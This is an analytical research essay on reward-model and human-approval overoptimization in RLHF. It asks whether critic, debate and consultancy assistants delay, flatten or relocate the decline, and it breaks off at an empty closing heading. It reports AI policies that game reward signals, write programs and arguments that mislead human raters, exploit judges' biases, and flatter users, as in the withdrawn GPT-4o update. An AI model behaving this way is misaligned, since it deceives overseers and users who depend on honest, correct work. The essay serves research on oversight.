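# Does AI assistance to human raters delay, flatten or relocate the overoptimization of their approval?

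## What is overoptimization of human approval, and how is AI assistance meant to help?

Developers rarely have a formula for what makes a summary, an answer or a program good, so they train AI language models on human judgment. People say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training makes outputs of that kind more likely. Overoptimization happens when this training goes too far, and approval keeps rising while the quality of the outputs levels off and then declines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern as a score that keeps improving during training while quality, measured separately, eventually degrades.

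One proposed remedy is to give the human rater an AI assistant that points out flaws in the work, or to have two AIs debate it in front of the rater. It is still unclear how this affects the rise and fall of quality. Most experiments either ask people to rate a fixed set of outputs, with no training, or train a model against an AI judge that stands in for a person.

### How human feedback trains a model

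In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They showed human raters two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate neural network that reads a post and a summary and outputs one number. Training adjusts the network until the difference between the numbers for two summaries predicts which one the rater will pick. The model whose outputs people judge is usually called the policy. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward model replaced human raters at this stage because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can give.

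Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize. It leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs for each request, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means more optimization.

Researchers often measure how far optimization has gone by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. Its unit is the nat. KL distance grows slowly with n in best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts it at about 6 nats for best-of-1,000 and about 10 for best-of-60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance for a similar gain, so KL distances are only comparable within one method.

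Stiennon's team reduced the reward by a penalty for KL distance. The penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it kept the summaries close to those the reward model had trained on, because the model's scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. To test how much less trustworthy, the team trained a range of policies, from lightly to heavily optimized, against an earlier version of the reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

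The experiment had real people judge policies at different strengths of optimization, which is rare in this literature. It showed the policy overoptimizing the reward model, but it could not have detected overoptimization of human approval, because those people's preferences were also the measure of quality.

### Two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) clearly separates the reward used in training, the human verdict, and correctness. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In its programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. A student with ten minutes to judge the program gave the human verdict. The training reward only required the program to pass the two simplest tests. The team chose this reward to imitate human raters, who wrote only two or three simple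 tests per program in a pilot study.

The difference between the training reward and the human verdict, which one could call the reward-model gap, exists because the reward model has limited capacity and has seen limited data. Stiennon's larger reward model, for example, was biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by padding its summaries, but a person who looks at them can reject them. Developers can also collect fresh verdicts on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, which closes some of the loopholes the policy has found.

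The rater gap is the difference between the human verdict and true quality, meaning the best available measure of whether the output is really good. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled its human evaluators by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Collecting new verdicts doesn't fix this problem, because each one can contain the same mistake, and a better reward model will reproduce that mistake more accurately.

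In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the reward-model gap was already small. The training reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The policy could therefore exploit mainly the weaknesses of the human raters, and after training they approved more programs even though the programs were no more correct. Exploiting the raters is also more dangerous than exploiting the reward model, because the bad output fools the people who might have rejected it.

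Something similar happened in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had helped weaken the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. The clicks were real human approval, and they rewarded behaviour that OpenAI did not want, though one incident cannot show how quality changes as optimization increases.

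The best-known measurements of overoptimization omit the rater gap. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model whose score they defined as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized policies against those. The rise and fall they found, and the formulas they fitted to it, therefore describe only the reward-model gap. They call this the main limitation of their work, and mention human labellers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. They point to recursive reward modelling, a form of AI assistance to the rater, as an approach to the rater gap.

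### Critiques, debate and consultancy

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot evaluate alone. If the policy writes fantasy novels, for example, reading a whole novel for every verdict is impractical, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and follows how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistant on them with ordinary feedback. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering. Judging becomes easier again if the policy also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to invent.

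The simplest form of assistance is the critique, a written statement of a flaw in an output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater who might have missed this now has one specific claim to check against the text. This should help for the same reason that confirming a reported bug in a program takes less skill than finding it. An AI that writes critiques, called a critic, can fail by objecting to things that are fine or by leaving out flaws it could have named.

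A critique may itself be wrong in ways too subtle for the rater, and then someone has to criticize the critique. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes continuing this exchange until it reaches a point that a judge can settle. Two AIs give answers to a question and take turns making statements in a zero-sum game, and the judge decides who wins. If one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can reply that the passport will not arrive in time, and the first can answer that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

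Irving's team support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They model the judge as a fast procedure H that outputs yes or no. If H checks an answer x to a question q without help, the system can solve problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) outputs yes". These problems form the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can raise any objection y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) outputs yes", which covers harder problems. With many alternating turns, the class grows to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

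Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. One debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number and gives the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points it out. The first debater then has to split that half in the same way, and this repeats until only a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and, at the end, check whether that number is prime.

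The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the final small step. Human judges do err, and OpenAI concedes in a companion post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that people may be poor judges of even the simplest disputed fact, or may believe whatever they want to believe. The proof therefore assumes that there is no rater gap at the last step, and whether debate narrows that gap in practice has to be tested by experiment.

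Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, define consultancy as a conversation between a judge and a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, because the expert argues just as hard for a wrong answer as for a right one. They also let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that debate could not do better simply by giving the judge more text.

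### Delay, flatten or relocate

Suppose a policy writes a program that counts the days between two dates but miscounts when 29 February falls between them. A rater tries two ordinary pairs of dates and approves the program. Training on that approval makes such programs more common, and eventually true quality falls. Now suppose the rater has an AI assistant that reports the leap-year bug.

Assistance may *delay* the peak. The rater rejects the program, and the policy has to move further from its starting point before it produces a fault that both rater and assistant overlook, perhaps one that appears only when the time zone changes. After that, quality falls as steeply as it would have without assistance.

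Assistance may instead *flatten* the decline. In that case, quality peaks after the same amount of optimization but then falls less, because the assistant catches many of the faulty programs that training would otherwise favour.

Assistance may instead *relocate* the exploitation, which is also called displacement. For example, the policy adds a comment claiming that a library handles leap years, the assistant repeats the comment, and the rater approves a program that she would otherwise have tested. If the assistant is also in training and is rewarded for persuading the rater, it may start reporting bugs that do not exist. In 2018, Leike's team raised a version of this problem by asking whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system it helps to train, and they left the question open.

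These outcomes can occur together, and displacement will look like a delay until the policy finds the assistant's weak spots. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. Adding a critic limited to short critiques kept the policy's accuracy near its peak for much longer than using the judge alone. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote increasingly long texts and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward length.

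### Why a more accurate rater need not have a later peak

An assistant can reduce raters' mistakes overall and still make them more likely to approve programs with a particular fault, so counting mistakes is not enough to test it. Suppose a rater judges 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, five of which have the time-zone fault. Working alone, she approves 80% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, whatever the fault, so she is right 75% of the time. With the assistant, she approves 85% of the correct programs and 5% of the ordinary wrong ones, but 90% of those with the time-zone fault, because the assistant wrongly tells her they are correct. Her accuracy rises to about 88%.

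Optimization, however, shifts the mix of programs toward whatever the rater approves most often. The unaided rater approves correct programs most often, but the assisted rater favors programs with the time-zone fault, so enough optimization against the assisted rater's approval will produce programs with that fault. Real people's mistakes are not spread as evenly as the unaided rater's, so optimizing for unaided approval also makes programs worse at some point. But a developer cannot tell from an average over today's outputs which mistakes the policy will later exploit.

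Experiments with AI judges partly support this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of answers to mathematics problems. The judge that scored higher on a static test (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The judge's readiness to accept a loophole, multiplied by how often the starting policy produced it, predicted which loophole would be exploited first. However, the researchers had planted the loopholes in the policy beforehand, because it hardly ever produced them by itself. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that AI models that check mathematical answers are more accurate than fixed rules in static tests, but more vulnerable once a policy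 trains against them.

Accuracy still helps somewhat. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which used no human raters, found that more accurate reward models tended to yield better policies. The rank correlation was about 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that AI judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled, though it was unclear whether they also took longer to be fooled. These comparisons all replace one judge or reward model with another. Adding an assistant is different, because the policy can then exploit the assistant's errors as well as the rater's.

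## What do onset and slope mean on the curve, and how could assistance change each?

A formula for the curve distinguishes delaying the peak from flattening the decline and makes both measurable. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Their experiments used a reward model in place of human raters, and it had no assistant, so applying the formulas to human raters with an assistant is an inference.

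### The experiment behind the formulas

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the label always went to the answer with the higher gold score. The team kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train the smaller reward models, or proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion. (A larger policy gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL distance.)

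Let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and let d be the square root of the KL distance. The two formulas are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are positive numbers the team fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization improves quality, and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses the improvement.

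The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several candidates. That formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies that quality rises infinitely fast.

### Where quality peaks and how fast it then falls

Quality peaks where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). Since α = 2βd*, the slope at any d is −2β(d − d*).

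For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. The curve peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where its height is βd*, so the slope can also be written as −β log(d/d*).

A larger α makes the peak later and higher but doesn't change the descent, measured relative to the peak. In best-of-n, a policy that goes a distance x past the peak loses βx² of quality, whatever α is. In reinforcement learning, the slope at a given multiple of the peak distance, such as twice that distance, doesn't depend on α. A smaller β both moves the peak further out and makes the descent gentler.

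For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. This hypothetical example starts with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for raters without help, and compares an assistant that only raises α with one that only lowers β.

| | α | β | KL distance at the peak | n at the peak | Quality at the peak | Quality lost one unit of d later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
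| Assistant raises α | 1.5 | 0.25 | 9 | about 22,000 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Assistant lowers β | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 | about 180,000 | 1.67 | 0.15 |

Both assistants delay the peak, but only the one that lowers β flattens the decline. The delays look very large when measured in n because KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. The formula for KL distance also assumes that the n outputs are all different. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a tighter bound that depends on each output's initial probability. If a policy already gives a particular short answer half the time, always choosing that answer moves the policy a KL distance of only log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

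In reinforcement learning, the onset is more sensitive because it depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β is 3, quality peaks at about 55 nats. Raising α by 10% moves the peak to about 99 nats.

The formulas also limit how the curve can flatten. For the slope to become gentler while the peak stays where it is, α and β have to shrink in the same proportion, which also lowers the peak. If an assistant preserved all the early gains and caught only the faults that appear late, neither formula could describe the resulting curve.

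Gao and colleagues improved the proxy rather than adding an assistant, and saw delay and flattening together. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had about the same α as smaller ones but a lower β. In best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. A penalty on KL distance left the curve and its peak where they were and only made the policy stop earlier along the curve, which can keep it from passing the peak.

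### How far to trust the shape

True quality rises and then falls in quite different settings, and the same method can lead to a mild decline on one task and a severe one on another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers policies rewarded for meeting the items on a scoring checklist. On medical questions unlike those in training, true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

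The exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

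This matters more for slope than for onset. An experimenter can read the peak off the data if the runs go past it. The estimated steepness of the decline further out depends on which formula one extrapolates, and the two formulas fit the data of Rafailov and colleagues almost equally well.

### Which errors belong to α and which to β

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of four ways this happens and connect three of them to their curves.

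*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a score is true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring outputs then partly means choosing lucky noise. For each unit of extra score, true quality rises on average by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If noise varies as much as quality does, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so the team ties this effect to α.

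*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer does not make it informative. The team expects this to affect the curve much as noise does.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization produces outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The team attributes β and the resulting decline mostly to this effect.

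If human errors divide in the same way, an assistant's effect depends on which errors it removes. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button adds noise, and an assistant that prevents such slips raises α. In the case above, where noise and quality have equal variance, halving the noise variance would raise α by about 15% and, if β stayed the same, would move the best-of-n peak a third further out in KL distance. An assistant would lower β if it exposed faults that raters cannot see and that become more common as the policy moves away from its starting point, such as the time-zone bug described earlier.

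The claim that noise alone never ruins the result depends on how large the errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error light-tailed if very large values become rare at least exponentially fast. They prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. When the error is heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are more common than that, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting policy. They examined two open reward models, whose scores appeared to be light-tailed. They also note that a bounded reward rules out this failure, and an approve-or-reject verdict is bounded.

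### Random errors and shared errors

A developer could also deal with random slips by collecting more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much that helps. Their model contains a large set of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy by a KL distance of at most K. The largest attainable gain is then roughly

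σ √(2 min(log M, K))

leaving aside a term for how many of the answers are relevant to any one request.

Both limits arise because the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. With a budget of K nats, the developer can pick roughly the best of e^K answers. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, so the developer cannot knowingly pick an answer better than the best of those. The tighter limit determines the gain. More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

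Aouad and colleagues also let the labels be wrong at random, more often when two answers are close in quality. The gain still grows as the same square root, and the noise changes only the constant multiplying it. With enough comparisons, that difference disappears too. An assistant that only removed independent errors would therefore help most when labels are scarce.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. Even when noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, the best gold score still grew roughly as predicted. The fits were somewhat looser than without noise, and for the smallest proxy, log M fit as well as its square root.

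The theory puts a ceiling on the gain but does not predict a decline. If K exceeds log M, even the best possible use of the data gains nothing further. The reward models the team trained fall short of that best use, so the team had to look for the peak in each run.

For human raters, a more serious omission is error that they all share. In the model, labels depend only on true quality and on noise that is independent from one comparison to the next. But if most raters like being agreed with, collecting more labels will not remove that preference from the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the bias remains even without the noise of limited data. When raters on balance favor answers that endorse a user's false belief, the learned reward favors them too.

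*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction between random and systematic error, and adds that raters who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction. Its example is a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in the chance of preferring one answer. Nobody would notice that in a single comparison, but optimization acts on the difference accumulated over many comparisons.

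AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote over more verdicts can make matters worse, because it may increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. An assistant that tends to make the same mistakes as the rater could do similar harm by confirming them.

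### What fresh labels do to the peak

Developers can already delay the peak without an assistant, by collecting fresh verdicts partway through training and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues extend their reinforcement learning formula to this case. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that distances in d add up across rounds, and that α and β stay the same. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

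R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then lies at d* = k exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far as with a single round, or k² times as far in KL distance. The slope is still −β log(d/d*). On these assumptions, fresh labels delay the peak without flattening the decline. To delay the peak as much as four rounds of labels do, an assistant would have to raise α/β by log 4, for example from 3 to about 4.4. The team warns that the formula must fail for large k, because each round then covers too short a distance for it to hold.

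Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and dropped below zero. After four rounds, they stayed positive even at large distances, so repeated labelling seems to have both delayed and flattened the decline. The benefit shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

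The experiment does not quite match the assumptions behind the formula. The most reliable version pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training a policy that had already overoptimized, the policy recovered poorly.

The gold model also served as the measure of quality, so its labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore had no rater gap, the part that fresh labels cannot close but an assistant might.

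### Curves that level off, and curves that collapse

Sometimes the curve never declines. Suppose raters approve every right answer and some wrong ones, but never score a wrong answer above a right one. The policy gives a right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer that raters approve 20% of the time. The developer draws n answers and picks one at random from those the raters approve. Since 30 of every 50 approved answers are right, accuracy rises toward 60% as n grows.

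Iyengar gives the exact formula. If a is the chance that a single output is both right and approved, and s is the chance that it is approved, the selected output is right with probability

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is 0.3 and s is 0.5. Accuracy is 30% for one draw, 45% for two, 56% for four and almost 60% for ten. An assistant that halves the wrong approvals, from 20% to 10%, raises the ceiling from 60% to 75% (30 out of 40). Accuracy still rises toward the ceiling with more draws, so there is no peak for the assistant to delay or decline for it to flatten.

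Real systems do get stuck this way. Iyengar found that choosing the most common of one small language model's answers to a set of mathematics problems never got much beyond 43% accuracy, although at least one of the sampled answers was right for 98% of the problems.

Whether such a curve has a peak also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to each false positive, such as a program that passes its tests but contains a subtle bug. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where false positives are more likely. Beyond some number of attempts, the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. If the penalty for each false positive is large enough, it is best not to attempt the task at all.

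Even a few wrong answers change the result completely if they can outscore the right ones. Iyengar shows that when a developer picks the top-scoring output, accuracy approaches the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are right, and the average over all approved answers no longer matters.

The earlier policy gives 30% right answers and 20% wrong but approved ones. If one in 1,000 of its outputs is a trap, meaning a wrong output that outscores everything else, then best-of-n picks a trap whenever the n outputs include one. The chance of that is 63% at n = 1,000. Accuracy falls from 59% at n = 10 to 54% at n = 100 and 22% at n = 1,000, and it approaches zero as n grows further.

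If an assistant exposes nine out of ten traps, only one output in 10,000 is still a trap. Accuracy then drops to 54% at n = 1,000 and to 22% at n = 10,000. If traps are a share ε of outputs, selection starts to pick them at n near 1/ε. Cutting ε tenfold therefore only delays the same collapse, by log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of KL distance.

The peak hardly moves in this example, from n = 9 without the assistant to n = 13 with it, because accuracy is almost flat before the collapse. Measuring only the peak's position would therefore miss a tenfold delay in the collapse. Defining onset by a threshold is more informative in such cases. Wang did this in runs where true accuracy stayed flat or fell without rising first, recording when a set share of wrong answers began to pass an AI judge.

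Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule, at least with AI judges. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the number of training steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to how often the starting policy produced a loophole and the judge accepted it. By this rule, if a loophole were ten times rarer, its exploitation would begin after about ten times as many training steps.

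### Why displacement would not fit the formulas

The fourth kind in the classification is *adversarial* Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates whatever scores it. Gao and colleagues left it out because their models were not capable enough to do this. They expected that more capable models might one day do so, that the change might come abruptly, and that their formulas could then fail.

Displacement can cause the same failure even if the policy intends nothing. Each formula describes a single smooth rise and fall, and the early part of the curve determines the rest. If exploitation moves to the assistant, quality may follow the better curve at first and later fall below it, and no single pair of α and β describes both parts.

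Suppose the assistant in the table that lowers β to 0.15 also vouches for a certain kind of wrong answer so convincingly that raters score it above everything else, and that one output in 20,000 is of this kind. A developer who runs best-of-n up to n = 1,000 would encounter such an answer in 5% of runs. The assistance would appear to work, with a gentler curve and a predicted peak at n of about 180,000. But at n = 20,000, the selected output would be one of these wrong answers 63% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that the formula predicted results well beyond its original data, but their setup had no assistant for the policy to exploit.

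The break may also be gradual. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in the scoring and tracked how policies learned to exploit them. Exploitation emerged so gradually that the paper reports its onset as an interval between an earliest and a latest step. With ordinary measurement noise, such a slow shift could be mistaken for a slightly larger β. To recognize it as displacement, an experimenter would also have to look at which wrong outputs the raters approve and what the assistant wrote about them.

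## How far does approval drift from correctness when people judge without help?

The best direct evidence about human raters comes from Wen and colleagues, whose programming task illustrated the rater gap earlier. They asked people without an AI assistant to judge a policy's outputs from before and after training, then compared those judgments with an answer key. The raters judged fixed sets of outputs and took no part in the training.

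### How the experiment worked

The team trained two policies, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people reading without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the alternative was the wrong option with the most votes. The other policy wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges.

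The training rewards imitated how people check such work. For reading, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier debate study. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. For programs, the reward was the two-test check described earlier.

Thirty-five raters then judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and the team had already dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, especially those who simply agreed with the policy. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from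 before or after training. They gave their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### What happened to the verdicts

Training raised approval in all three setups, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
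| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so both rates are for the same questions, whereas the error rates cover all outputs. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

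The error rate is w + m, where w is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved and m is the share that are right but rejected. Approval minus correctness is w − m, so if correctness stayed exactly flat, the rise in w is half the sum of the rises in error rate and approval. For programs, w rose by about 14 points and m hardly changed, so nearly all the added errors were wrong programs that raters approved. For reading with the task-specific reward model, w rose by about 11 points and m by about 5, and the extra rejections of right answers partly cancelled the rise in approval. Approval rose least in this setup even though the raters' judgment deteriorated most, so a developer watching only approval would have underestimated the problem.

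In each of the three setups, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, so a few gullible raters could not have produced the result. The raters did not put in less effort either. The reading raters used their full three minutes both times, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

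The team also trained policies to be correct, with the answer key or the full set of tests as the reward. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the drift, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Why the wrong answers convinced people

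The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, raters often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical, or that the argument switched from one answer to the other. After training, the policy argued for one answer throughout, supported it with plausible statistics or selected quotations, and made subtler errors of cause and effect. Raters approved wrong answers with complete confidence more often than before.

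Wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the first test a rater tried, while those from the trained policy could pass all three to five of a rater's tests and still fail most of the official ones. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but only the trained policy's program passed the rater's tests. The trained policy wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests. It also made fewer of the obvious errors that raters tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

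An assistant that only ran a few more simple tests on the programs would repeat the check that the model had already learned to pass. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors like these.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a serious criticism of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They examined the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

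The policy therefore had little chance of becoming more correct, so it is unsurprising that correctness stayed flat in the reading task. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the policy had learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model and prompts but shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain seems to come from the full stories, while the original decline depended on the model or the prompts.

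Wen's team replied to Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters with limited time cannot check long texts either. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that the human judges in the earlier debate study had other sources of information. Another problem is that the raters in the final evaluation did have the passage, so the reward model was given less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

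The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people by this much, but it doesn't change the finding that raters approved about two thirds of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. The critics' corrected policy still got 28% of its answers wrong, and because they did not repeat the human study, it is unknown whether those answers had become more convincing.

The programming result is better supported, though some doubt remains. The software shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read, but they did not retrain the programming policy to test this.

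### Approval in a deployed product

The critics accept that optimizing for feedback can mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented example.

According to OpenAI's own account, its standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the experts' unease and released the update. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring following the full release.

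OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply has not yet seen the results of following it.

OpenAI had no answer key to compare approval with, and the update combined several changes. The company suspected that these changes, which looked beneficial separately, had together tipped the model into sycophancy. The warning came from a few people looking closely, so collecting approval from more users would not have helped.

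### The missing human curve

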